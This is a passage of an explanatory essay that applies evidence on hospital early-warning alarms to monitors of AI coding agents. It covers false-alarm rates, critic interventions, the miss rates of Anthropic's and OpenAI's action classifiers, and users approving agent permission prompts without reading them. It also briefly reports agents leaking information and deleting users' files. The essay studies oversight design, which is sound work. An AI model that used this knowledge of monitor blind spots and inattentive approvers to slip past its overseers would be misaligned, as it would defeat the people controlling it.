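An override is justified if dismissing the alarm was reasonable given what the clinician knew at the time, and a missed warning if the alarm was right and the clinician should have acted. To tell the two apart, most of the studies that Poly and colleagues reviewed had pharmacists or physicians check each override against the patient's chart and published guidelines. Agreement between reviewers was high in the studies that measured it, with a kappa of 0.79 to 0.97 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce).

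Another approach is to check whether the patient came to harm. Five of the 23 studies did this, and all five linked inappropriate overrides to more harm from drugs. But a single patient's outcome can be misleading about whether the override was appropriate. A doctor may ignore a genuine warning and the patient may still recover because a nurse noticed the problem an hour later, or a patient may have a heart attack after a sensible override.

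Deterioration alarms look more accurate in chart reviews than in automatic counts. *Treatment Recommendations for Clinical Deterioration on the Wards*, by Pulick, Carey and colleagues, used physicians' reviews of 3,995 hospital stays in which the eCART score crossed its alarm threshold. The physicians found real deterioration in 2,480 (62%). The others were false alarms, caused for example by a fast heartbeat in a patient who had just got out of bed. In the comparison by Edelson and colleagues, only 27% of the patients flagged by eCART got worse. The hospitals and thresholds differed, but much of the gap probably comes from the definition of deterioration. Edelson and colleagues counted only deaths and transfers to intensive care, whereas the reviewers could also count patients who became seriously ill and recovered on the ward. The treatments that the reviewers most often considered lifesaving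 were antibiotics and similar drugs, followed by extra fluids, and a ward can provide both. Many alarms that automatic counts treat as false may therefore have been correct.

### What clinicians and a model each miss

Whether staff should trust their own judgment over an alarm depends on which is right when they disagree. Verma, Pou-Prom and colleagues (2023), in *Developing and Validating a Prediction Model For Death or Critical Illness*, tested this on a general medicine ward at St. Michael's Hospital in Toronto. On weekdays, a research assistant asked nurses and doctors which of their patients were likely to die or need intensive care during their stay. The researchers compared the answers with the highest risk that a neural network had given each patient in the previous 48 hours. The clinicians didn't see the network's forecasts.

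The study covered 960 hospital stays. The table shows typical results when the researchers drew one clinician's answer at random for each stay. The last column is calculated from the published percentages.

| Who predicted death or intensive care | Stays | Stays with death or intensive care |
|---|---|---|
| Both the clinician and the model | 11 | 7 (60%) |
| Only the model | 23 | 8 (35%) |
| Only the clinician | 54 | 14 (27%) |
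| Neither | 872 | 32 (4%) |

Clinicians alone caught about a third of the events, and the model alone caught about a quarter. Flagging every patient whom either of them rated high-risk caught 49%, with a positive predictive value of 33%. This rule always catches at least as many events as either predictor alone, but it usually produces more false alarms. Here the share of correct alarms didn't fall, because the patients whom only the model flagged were about as likely to get worse as those whom the clinicians flagged.

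If the clinicians had seen those 23 extra alarms and overridden them all, they would have been right about 15 patients and wrong about 8. The clinicians and the model together still missed more than half of all events, so it is only moderately reassuring when both agree that a patient is safe.

The AUROCs, 0.64 for clinicians and 0.77 for the model, understate the clinicians' performance. Clinicians could answer only yes or no, while the model produced a graded score, which makes it easier to rank patients correctly. The F1 scores, which compare both at a fixed threshold, were almost equal at 0.33 and 0.32. Doctors were better at predicting deaths, and the model was better at predicting transfers to intensive care. The study was small, with 61 events at one hospital, and four of the researchers are co-inventors of a similar system that a start-up company acquired. The study also does not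 show what clinicians would do with the model's forecasts if they saw them.

### A score that reads nurses' worry

CONCERN, short for Communicating Narrative Concerns Entered by RNs (registered nurses), builds nurses' clinical judgment into its risk score. A worried nurse may measure a patient's breathing every two hours, check vital signs in the middle of the night, or withhold a scheduled drug. The model detects such behavior mainly from the times and types of entries in the patient's record, and slightly from the wording of nurses' notes, according to Patient Safety Solutions' *New Early Warning System Integrates Nurse Surveillance Patterns* (2025). It shows the care team a green, yellow or red risk level, updated hourly.

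Like Epic's first sepsis model, CONCERN relies on signs that staff have already recognized a problem, but its designers chose those signs deliberately, to pass a nurse's worry on to people who may not know about it. According to *Healthcare Process Modeling to Phenotype Clinician Behaviors*, colleagues rarely look at the comments where nurses record their concerns.

Sarah Rossetti of Columbia University and colleagues tested the system in a cluster-randomized trial, which randomized whole hospital units instead of individual patients. NEJM Journal Watch reports that 74 units in two health systems took part. In units where staff could see the score, 0.55% of patients died in the hospital, compared with 0.95% in the others, a difference of one death for every 250 patients. After adjustment for differences between patients, the risk of death was 36% lower (95% confidence interval 22% to 47%,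 according to a summary by Peter Liu). *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives*, from Columbia University Irving Medical Center, reports that hospital stays were also more than half a day shorter on average.

Unplanned transfers to intensive care rose by 25%, but fewer patients died, so the increase probably came from staff moving patients sooner. Counting every such transfer as a failure would have made the alarm look harmful.

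This is the best evidence that a warning score can save lives, because randomization makes it unlikely that the units with the score had healthier patients or were already improving. But the effect is large for a colored symbol in a patient's record, and the trial covered only two health systems, so the benefit may be smaller elsewhere.

### Alarms that a nurse screens first

Kaiser Permanente, a health system in California, had a person review risk scores before they reached the ward. Its Advance Alert Monitor estimates every hour how likely a patient is to die on the ward or need an unplanned transfer to intensive care within 12 hours. At the alarm threshold of 8% risk, the monitor catches 49% of deteriorations and raises one new alarm per day for every 35 patients.

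In the first two hospitals, clinicians could see the scores on their screens. *What Do We Do After the Pilot Is Done?* describes how Kaiser removed these displays when it extended the program to 19 more hospitals. Since then, a specially trained nurse at a remote site has received each alarm and checked the patient's chart. If the alarm looks genuine, the remote nurse calls a rapid-response nurse at the hospital, who has no regular patients. The rapid-response nurse examines the patient and contacts the doctor, who can start a rescue plan or arrange a discussion about palliative care. The remote nurse keeps following the patient to make sure each step happens.

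Escobar and colleagues (2020), in *Automated Identification of Adults at Risk for In Hospital Clinical Deterioration*, compared 15,487 hospital stays in which the alarm went off with 28,462 in which it would have gone off if the program had been running. Within 30 days, 15.8% of patients in the first group and 20.4% in the second had died. After adjustment, the risk of death was 16% lower with the program, and the researchers estimate that this amounts to 520 fewer deaths per year. Patients who never reached the alarm threshold did no worse with the program, so the extra attention to other patients didn't seem to come at their expense.

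The hospitals started the program at different times, mostly in an order that suited the implementation teams, so this wasn't a randomized trial. The researchers adjusted for severity of illness and the trend over time. But they found no clear change in treatments, vital-sign checks or patients' care instructions that could explain the lower death rate, and they couldn't rule out a broader change in hospital culture as the cause.

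### Toronto and New Jersey

CHARTWatch runs on the same Toronto ward where clinicians had competed with a neural network. Staff had a fixed procedure for responding to its high-risk alarms. Verma, Stukel and colleagues (2024) evaluated the system in a nonrandomized controlled study. Unity Health Toronto, which runs the hospital, reports a 26% reduction in unanticipated deaths. According to Notebookcheck, the unadjusted death rate fell from 2.1% to 1.6%. *Equity Signals from a Deployed Early Warning Model* gives the period of use as late 2020 to mid-2022, with earlier patients as the comparison. The COVID-19 pandemic changed both hospital care and the mix of patients during that time, so it is hard to attribute the whole difference in deaths to the alarm.

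Rutgers Health's *RWJBarnabas Health and Rutgers Researchers Find AI Tool Helps Detect Patients* describes a study of 11 New Jersey hospitals in which software automatically notified a rapid-response team when a patient reached the highest risk category on the Epic Deterioration Index. The team's visits to high-risk patients rose from 25.3% of stays to 37.5%, and deaths among these patients fell from 23.1% to 18.6%. In the comparison by Edelson and colleagues, this index ranked patients less accurately than plain NEWS, so a score of middling accuracy may still be useful if it gets an expert to the bedside. However, the study compared periods before and after the change, and the hospitals also trained their staff and raised awareness of deterioration, so the score's own contribution is unknown.

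### Systems that made no difference

Many warning systems have not measurably helped patients. *Unplanned transfers from wards to intensive care units* notes that neither systematic reviews nor randomized trials had found a clear benefit from NEWS or similar scores. Verma, Pou-Prom and colleagues cite a review in which only four of 18 studies of automated alarms reported significantly better outcomes for patients.

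In one of the randomized trials, *A randomized trial of real‐time automated clinical deterioration alerts*, Kollef and colleagues sent alarms for some patients to a rapid-response team and hid the alarms for others. Transfers to intensive care were almost the same in both groups, at 17.8% and 18.2%. Escobar and colleagues report that patients in the alarm group left the hospital sooner but were no less likely to die there. With only 571 patients, the trial could have missed a worthwhile benefit. If the groups were equal in size, the margin of error for the difference in transfers was about 6 percentage points, while a 16% relative reduction would have been a difference of only about 3 points.

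Escobar and colleagues also describe a study by Bedoya and others in which an automated version of NEWS changed neither deaths nor transfers to intensive care. The number of alerts frustrated clinicians, and ward nurses largely ignored the score.

### What the successful systems have in common

| System | Who received the alarm | Change in deaths |
|---|---|---|
| CONCERN | The whole care team | 36% lower risk |
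| Kaiser | A remote nurse, then a rapid-response team | 16% lower risk |
| CHARTWatch | Doctors and nurses on the ward | 26% fewer unanticipated deaths |
| Epic index in New Jersey | A rapid-response team | 18% lower odds |
| Kollef and colleagues | A rapid-response team | No change |
| Automated NEWS | Nurses and other ward staff | No change |

Who receives the alarms does not by itself explain the results. Kaiser did not send the alarms to ward staff, but in the CONCERN trial everyone could see the score, and the effect was larger. A rapid-response team received the alarms both in New Jersey and in Kollef and colleagues' trial, but the results differed.

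Clear rules for responding to alarms are a more plausible factor. Kaiser and CHARTWatch both specified what had to happen after an alarm, and the review of 18 studies also emphasized response procedures and the involvement of senior doctors. In Toronto, the developers had also asked staff how many false alarms they could tolerate, and they set the threshold of the model in the 2023 study to match the answer, which was two for every correct alarm.

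A fast response may also help patients. *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine* reports that the hospital death rate was 3.3 percentage points lower when clinicians acted on a TREWS alert within three hours than when nobody addressed it. But clinicians chose which alerts to answer, and they may have answered fastest on well-staffed wards, where patients do better anyway.

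Most of these studies weren't randomized, so a well-organized hospital might have improved without any alarm. A trial that gave every hospital the same score but varied how staff responded to it would be much more informative than another comparison of scores. Kaiser could also spread the cost of screening by remote nurses over 21 hospitals, which a single small hospital could not do.

### How a working alarm spoils its own data

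When an alarm leads staff to rescue a patient, it looks like a false alarm in the hospital's records. Suppose 1,000 patients have a certain pattern of vital signs, and 300 of them will get worse if nobody intervenes. Another 9,000 don't have the pattern, and 180 of them will get worse. A score trained on such patients gives those with the pattern a 30% risk, and the hospital sets the alarm to go off at 20%. Staff respond to all 1,000 alarms and rescue 180 of the 300 patients who would have gotten worse. A year later, the developers retrain the score on the new records.

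| | Score tested silently | Alarm in use | After retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with the pattern who get worse | 300 | 120 | 300 |
| Risk that the score gives them | 30% | 30% | 12% |
| Apparent positive predictive value | 30% | 12% | No alarms |
| Apparent sensitivity | 62.5% | 40% | 0% |

The score's accuracy seems to drop sharply as soon as the hospital starts using it, although it identifies the same patients as before. Retraining makes the problem much worse. Only 12% of patients with the pattern get worse in the new records, because clinicians responded to the alarms. The retrained score therefore stays below the threshold, nobody responds, and 180 patients who would have been rescued get worse. Another round of retraining would bring the alarm back. Medical statisticians have described this problem, in which a prediction model's success undermines its later performance.

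The 12% is a valid estimate of the risk under usual care, which now includes the alarm and the staff's response. But to decide whether to respond, staff need to know the risk if they don't, which is still 30%.

Real effects are usually smaller than in this example, so retraining would first remove alarms for patients just above the threshold. If Kaiser's program prevented 16% of deteriorations, retraining would lower a predicted risk of 30% only to 25%, still far above the 8% threshold. But a predicted risk of 9% would fall to 7.6%, and that patient would no longer trigger an alarm.

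A retrained score can also overestimate risk, if staff transfer flagged patients to intensive care as a precaution and the developers count every transfer as a deterioration. CONCERN increased transfers and Kaiser's program reduced them, so developers can't assume the direction of the error. CONCERN also depends on nurses' vigilance. If nurses began to rely on the score and checked worrying patients less often, the score would lose its main source of information.

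One remedy is to train only on records from before the alarm existed. Kaiser trained its score on patients admitted between 2010 and 2013, and the first hospital began using it in November 2013. Such records become outdated as treatments and patients change. Another remedy is chart review, since a reviewer can recognize that a patient was deteriorating even if treatment worked. In the example, accurate reviewers would still count 300 correct alarms. But chart review takes expert time. Physicians had to read about 4,000 charts to produce Pulick and colleagues' data.

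Developers can also measure how much the response changes outcomes and correct the records for it. *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* (2024) applied a regression discontinuity design to the Epic index, comparing patients just above the alarm threshold with those just below it. The two groups have nearly the same risk, so a sudden difference in outcomes at the threshold is probably due to the response. This design measures the effect only near the threshold, so it provides little evidence about patients at very high risk.

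The most direct way to measure the risk without a response is to withhold a small share of alarms at random. In the example, withholding 5% would leave 50 flagged patients without a response. About 15 would get worse, which would show that the risk was still around 30%, give or take 13 percentage points. But staff would have rescued 9 of those 15 if they had received the alarms. A hospital that introduces an alarm ward by ward can collect similar data without switching off a working alarm, as long as it calculates the scores everywhere from the start and hides them on wards that don't have the alarm yet.

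## When does acting on a warning do more good than harm?

Acting on a warning does more good than harm if the losses it prevents outweigh the harm caused by responding to false alarms. For a severe harm, this can be true even when more than 90% of alarms are false. But a response can also ruin runs that were going well. One study of language-model agents used a critic with an AUROC of 0.94 to decide when to intervene. Even with the best version of the system, the change in success rates ranged from −30 to +2.8 percentage points, depending on the agent and the tasks. Leaving the decision to a person often doesn't help, because people approve nearly everything an agent asks to do.

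### Why most alarms for a rare harm are false

Suppose a coding agent does something harmful in one run in 1,000, and a monitor has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99%. Over 100,000 runs, the results would be:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful runs | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Harmless runs | 999 | 98,901 | 99,900 |
| All runs | 1,089 | 98,911 | 100,000 |

Only 90 of the 1,089 alarms are genuine, a positive predictive value of 8%. Catching all 100 harmful runs would raise this to 9%. For half of the alarms to be genuine, the false alarm rate would have to fall from 1% to 0.09%.

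Benchmarks tend to understate the problem of false alarms because they contain far more failures than ordinary use does. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026), 87% of the test runs failed, so 97% to 99% of the detector's flags were correct. The paper notes that most flags would be false at realistic failure rates. *PreAct-Bench* (2026) assumes that 8% of cases are harmful, and calls a monitor informative if it catches at least 75% of them and at least 70% of its flags are correct. A monitor that just meets both thresholds flags 2.8% of harmless cases. If only one case in 1,000 were harmful, about 3% of its flags would be correct. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) limits the share of harmless runs that a monitor may flag, because a benchmark F1 score is a poor guide to how a monitor performs in use.

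The false alarm rate also depends on whether it is measured per action or per run. *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (2026) describes a probe that detects tool calls in which an agent leaks information. Of the calls it flagged, 24% were real leaks. With a threshold meant to flag 5% of calls, 59% of runs had at least one flag. That may be acceptable if a reviewer reads only the flagged calls, but a system that halted the agent at the first flag would interrupt most runs.

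### How likely must the harm be?

Suppose an alarm has a probability q of being genuine. If it is, the company will lose an amount L unless someone stops the agent, and stopping it averts a share e of that loss. Each stop costs c, whether or not the alarm is genuine. Stopping the agent pays on average if

q · e · L > c, or q > c / (e · L)

For example, suppose a stop costs $20 of an engineer's time, an erased database costs $10,000, and stopping the agent averts 80% of that loss. The threshold is 20 / 8,000 = 0.25%, so an alarm that is genuine 8% of the time is well worth acting on. Over the 100,000 runs, the 1,089 stops would cost about $22,000 and avert $720,000 in losses. Stopping every run for a check would cost $2 million and avert only $800,000.

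The threshold is much higher for an ordinary failure. If a failed run wastes $50 of computation and a stop saves half of it, the threshold is 20 / 25 = 80%. The same alarm would lose money because only 8% of its warnings are genuine.

The physicians Pauker and Kassirer proposed this kind of calculation for medical treatment in 1975. As Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018) restate it in *The threshold model revisited*, a doctor should treat a patient if the probability of disease exceeds

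1 / (1 + B/H)

where B is the net benefit of treating someone who has the disease and H is the net harm of treating someone who doesn't. This is the same threshold as above, with B = e · L − c and H = c.

The threshold also reveals how much worse someone considers a missed case than a false alarm. Vickers, Cronin and colleagues (2008), in *Extensions to decision curve analysis*, give the example of a man who would have a biopsy if his risk of prostate cancer were at least 20%. He implicitly considers a missed cancer four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. They compare alarms by their net benefit:

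net benefit = true alarms / n − (false alarms / n) × t / (1 − t)

where n is the number of cases and t is the threshold. Suppose an operator considers a broken glass four times as bad as a needless stop, so t is 20%. For the 1,000 invented trips with the glass, the net benefit is 0.050 if the alarm goes off above 20%, 0.038 if it goes off above 50%, and 0.033 if it goes off above 5%. Stopping every trip gives −0.125, which is worse than having no alarm. This calculation assumes that every alarm comes in time and that the forecasts are calibrated.

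False alarms also cause alarm fatigue, as hospitals have found. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2025) describes how OpenAI accounted for this when building an automatic code reviewer. OpenAI wanted each comment to be worth more than the time spent checking it plus the damage from a possible false alarm. It accepted that the reviewer would miss some more bugs in exchange for fewer false alarms, because developers bypass a noisy tool. Preventing severe harm can therefore justify many false alarms, but only as long as people still respond to them.

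### When the response does the damage

*The Intervention Paradox* (Vasudev, Russak and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when an agent receives a critic's warnings while it works. The critic was a language model with 0.6 billion parameters, trained on 7,636 steps from recorded runs, with each step labeled with the final outcome of its run. It had an AUROC of 0.94 on tasks it hadn't seen, though part of that may come from recognizing difficult tasks.

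The system intervened when the predicted probability of failure exceeded 60%, up to three times per run. The researchers tried two interventions:

- Rollback undid the agent's last action and let it try again.
- Append let the action stand but told the agent that it might lead to failure.

They tested each one with the critic's raw forecasts and with recalibrated ones, which made four versions. The tasks came from three benchmarks: 100 HotPotQA questions that require combining several facts, 30 GAIA tasks that involve research with tools, and 202 simulated household tasks from ALFWorld. The critic had been trained on runs from the first two but not from ALFWorld. The table shows average success rates over two or three passes.

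| Benchmark | Agent | No critic | Best version | Worst version | Change with best version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotPotQA | Qwen-3-8B | 57.0% | 54.7% | 49.7% | −2.3 |
| HotPotQA | GLM-4.7 | 70.3% | 70.3% | 66.7% | 0.0 |
| HotPotQA | MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0% | 38.5% | 34.7% | −25.5 |
| GAIA | Qwen-3-8B | 18.9% | 14.5% | 8.9% | −4.4 |
| GAIA | GLM-4.7 | 34.4% | 31.1% | 23.3% | −3.3 |
| GAIA | MiniMax-M2.1 | 46.7% | 16.7% | 12.2% | −30.0 |
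| ALFWorld | Qwen-3-8B | 5.8% | 8.6% | 6.9% | +2.8 |
| ALFWorld | GLM-4.7 | 14.7% | 15.8% | 13.4% | +1.1 |
| ALFWorld | MiniMax-M2.1 | 16.1% | 16.6% | 15.3% | +0.5 |

The interventions helped only on ALFWorld, where the agents failed most tasks anyway. Elsewhere, nearly all the harm came from interventions in the first two steps, when the agent already had the right answer. In one case, the agent correctly answered "1974", received three warnings, searched at length and settled on "2004". MiniMax-M2.1 often kept reconsidering until it ran out of steps, and the share of its HotPotQA runs that ended without an answer rose from 3.3% to 46.1%.

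Vasudev and colleagues conclude that the agent's reaction to being interrupted matters more than the critic's accuracy. For Qwen-3-8B on HotPotQA, intervening at random moments, about as often as the critic did, gave a success rate of 49%, compared with 51% for the critic in the same test and 57% without interventions. None of the six thresholds they tried, between 40% and 90%, brought the success rate above 54%.

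But the critic was less accurate in use than its AUROC suggests. In one pass over the 100 questions, Qwen-3-8B answered 58 correctly on its own, yet 78 runs received three or more interventions. At least 36 of those runs must have been on questions the agent could answer without help. Although the critic ranked cases well, it interrupted most of the runs that didn't need help, so this experiment can't show how much damage a monitor with few false alarms would do.

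Even a perfect critic, one that triggered interventions only in runs that were going to fail, would have raised success rates on HotPotQA by only 4.0 to 7.7 points, because rollback rescued just 11% to 18% of the failing runs. Running each task twice and always choosing the better result would have added 6.7 to 11.0 points, but this also requires a perfect judge and takes twice the computation.

### A rule for when to intervene

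Whether an intervention raises the success rate depends on three numbers. The failure rate p is the share of runs that fail without intervention. The recovery rate r is the share of those runs that succeed with it. The disruption rate d is the share of otherwise successful runs that fail because of it. The change in the success rate is

p · r − (1 − p) · d

The first term is the share of all runs that the intervention rescues, and the second is the share that it ruins. The change is positive if p · r > d − p · d, or

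p > d / (r + d)

In the pass over HotPotQA described above, the interventions rescued 7 of 42 failing runs and ruined 11 of 58 successful ones. The recovery rate was 0.17 and the disruption rate 0.19, so the failure rate had to exceed a threshold of 0.53 for the interventions to help. It was 0.42, and the agent solved four fewer tasks.

For ALFWorld, Vasudev and colleagues estimated the three numbers in a pilot with 50 tasks. Qwen-3-8B failed 89% of them, the recovery rate was 0.12 and the disruption rate was 0.56. The threshold was therefore 0.56 / (0.12 + 0.56) = 0.82. The failure rate was higher than that, so the rule predicted a gain:

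0.89 × 0.12 − 0.11 × 0.56 = 0.045

or 4.5 percentage points. The test on all 202 tasks did show a gain, but the best version added only 2.8 points. The agent also failed more often there, 94.2% of the time, and at that failure rate the pilot's numbers predict a gain of 8.1 points. The pilot got the direction right but not the size. With so few successes in 50 tasks, the disruption rate is very uncertain. The recovery rate matters too, because at 0.07 instead of 0.12 the predicted gain would vanish.

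The rule is arithmetic, so it always holds for the runs that supplied the numbers. It is useful as a forecast only if later runs have similar recovery and disruption rates, and Vasudev and colleagues warn against applying rates from one kind of task to another. Their benchmarks were also small. They estimate that they could reliably detect only changes of at least 12 points on GAIA and 4 points on ALFWorld, where the gain they found was less than 4 points. All three agents ran in the same software framework.

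The study also measured task success and not harm, so the rule gives a rescued run and a ruined run equal weight. If preventing a harmful run is worth L and ruining a good run costs K, intervening pays if

p · r · L > (1 − p) · d · K

If one run in 1,000 is harmful, acting on the warning at the pilot's recovery and disruption rates is worthwhile only if the harm is more than about 4,700 times as bad as a ruined run. With a more selective alarm that interrupted 1% of good runs, ruined all of those, and prevented harm in 45% of the harmful ones, the harm would need to be about 22 times as bad.

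### Choosing a response

An operator can respond to an alarm in several ways, which differ in how much harm a false alarm does and how much a late alarm can still prevent.

| Response | Cost of a false alarm | What a late alarm can still save |
|---|---|---|
| Log the run for later review | A reviewer's time | Future runs, and any damage that people can repair |
| Warn the agent | The agent may abandon a correct approach | The remaining steps, if the agent heeds the warning |
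| Pause | A delay, or a fall if a robot freezes in mid-step | Anything that hasn't happened yet |
| Ask a person | A delay and some of the person's attention | Anything that hasn't happened by the time the person answers |
| Undo the last actions | The work done in those actions | Deleted files with a backup, but not a sent email |
| Stop the run | All the unfinished work | Anything that hasn't happened yet |

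Logging is the least disruptive response to an alarm, and it can work well when alarms are rare. SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that OpenAI monitored tens of millions of its internal coding runs over five months. About 1,000 conversations triggered moderate alerts, many of them during deliberate tests, and none triggered the highest level. At that rate, people can read every alert. But they review the logs afterwards, so logging can't prevent the first loss.

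Most agent actions can be undone. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of the actions agents took through its public interface were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Anthropic's model Claude judged each action separately. If the estimate is roughly right, operators could reserve the most disruptive responses for a small share of actions.

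Of the possible responses to a warning, stopping the run does the most harm if the run was going well. For programming agents, current monitors' early forecasts are far too inaccurate to justify stopping runs, even when the only aim is to save computation.

Some companies use a milder form of stopping, which blocks a single action and lets the agent look for another way. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes such a system for Anthropic's coding agent. A fast classifier checks every action that could do real damage, and a slower one rechecks the actions it flags. The fast classifier alone blocked 8.5% of harmless actions and missed 6.6% of dangerous ones. Together, the two blocked only 0.4% of harmless actions but missed 17% of dangerous ones, though the 17% figure is based on just 52 real cases. After a needless block, the agent usually has to retry once. After three blocks in a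 row or 20 in total, the system stops the agent and escalates to a person.

OpenAI's version works similarly. In *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) follow 10,000 typical actions, of which 9,280 stayed inside a restricted environment. A separate agent reviewed the other 720 and rejected seven. The coding agent then found a safer way to continue in four cases and stopped to ask the user in the other three.

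Rollback in Vasudev and colleagues' study also affected only one action at a time, but it did much more damage. One likely reason is that the critic intervened in most runs. Another is that its warnings indicated only that failure was likely, while both companies' systems evaluate a particular action and describe what is wrong with it. Neither company has published recovery and disruption rates, so the results can't be compared directly.

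An operator can also use different responses at different probabilities of harm. Pauker and Kassirer (1980) proposed two thresholds for the probability of disease in *The Threshold Approach to Clinical Decision Making*. The doctor does nothing if the probability is below the lower threshold, orders another test if it is between the two, and treats the patient immediately if it is above the upper one. For an agent, asking a person can take the place of the test. In the database example, suppose a person needs $2 worth of time to check an alarm and always judges it correctly. Asking is then the best response if the probability of harm is between 0.025% and 90%. The range is this wide only if the person pays attention.

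### How people respond to permission prompts

Coding agents often ask for permission before they run a command or change a file. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of these requests. The company had earlier reported 93%. But users reject 39% of the plans that the agent presents before starting work.

Like a high override rate in a hospital, a high approval rate alone doesn't prove carelessness, because most requests are harmless. To find out what people miss, Anthropic paid 1,053 testers and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's automatic classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers had less reason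 to be careful because they weren't working on their own projects. Anthropic published the results to explain why it was making the classifier the default.

Surveys and incident reports also suggest that people often approve actions without looking closely. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents and found that 64% often approved at least one type of action without close review. The share was almost as high (61%) among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code. Developers who knew of security or privacy problems involving agents were more likely to approve actions without close review than those who didn't (70% against 43%). Only 20% of all respondents logged or audited what their agents did.

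*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the approval request didn't show what the command would do to the files. For example, a request to run a script looks routine even if the script deletes a folder. The software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) said they became less careful over time and clicked through familiar requests. The paper suggests that requests should show whether the user can undo the action.

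Experienced users may be replacing one kind of oversight, approving actions in advance, with another, interrupting the agent as it works. In Anthropic's data on agent autonomy, the share of sessions with fully automatic approval rose from about 20% among new users to over 40% among those with 750 sessions. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users.

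If people catch only 13.6% of dangerous actions, asking them is rarely the best response to an alarm. In the database example, the range of probabilities that an alarm is genuine for which asking is best shrinks from 0.025%–90% to about 0.18%–0.26%. An alarm that is genuine 8% of the time should then stop the agent immediately. People would probably pay more attention to rare alarms than to routine requests, so the real range is likely to be wider. Operators can measure how well people respond to alarms by occasionally planting a harmless test alarm.

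### Testing a monitor before using it

A silent trial runs the monitor on real cases without showing anyone its warnings. *The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman et al., 2022) describes one that tested a model for predicting from ultrasound images which infants with swollen kidneys will need surgery. The model's AUROC fell from 0.90 on earlier patients to 0.50 in the silent trial, where it flagged every kidney, mainly because the images were in a different file format from those used in training. After the researchers fixed this, the AUROC on the same patients rose to 0.85, and a second silent trial gave 0.91. The error did not worsen any patient's care.

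A silent trial is also a good way to measure how many alarms people would have to handle. *Accelerating health system innovation* describes how, before a silent trial, Duke University's hospitals estimate the number of alerts per shift, the time each one takes, and the consequences of false alarms and missed cases. Operators of an agent monitor could do the same and also record lead times and within-task AUROC.

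Measuring sensitivity is harder when harm is rare. If one run in 1,000 is harmful, a silent trial of 10,000 runs would contain only about ten harmful runs. If the monitor caught nine of ten, its true sensitivity could be anywhere from about 55% to almost 100%. Developers therefore also need to test the monitor on planted or simulated harmful actions, although these may be easier to detect than real ones.

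The next step is a small pilot in which the monitor can intervene. *DEPLOYR*, which describes a system for testing prediction models in hospitals, argues that the final test of a model is how it changes outcomes, not how well it ranks cases. Vasudev and colleagues recommend running 50 to 100 tasks with and without the intervention to estimate the recovery and disruption rates. When harm is rare, such a pilot can measure only disruption, because it will probably include no harm to prevent. If one run in 1,000 is harmful, the chance of seeing none in 50 tasks is 95%. The pilot can still reveal that a monitor ruins good runs, as it would have for MiniMax-M2.1.

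Once the monitor is in use, someone should regularly review dismissed alarms. If staff dismissed 97% of the 1,089 alarms in the first example, at least 57 of those dismissed would be genuine, and a reviewer who checked 100 dismissed alarms at random would find about five genuine ones. *Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing* (2026) ranks a monitor's alarms to help people decide which to review first. It doesn't silence any, because an alarm that looks false may be genuine.

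Random checks are much less useful for finding harm that the monitor missed. In the same example, only ten of the 98,911 runs without an alarm are harmful, so a reviewer would have to read nearly 10,000 runs on average to find one. Reports from users are a better source. OpenAI compared its internal monitor's alerts with problems that employees had reported separately and found that the monitor had flagged all of them.
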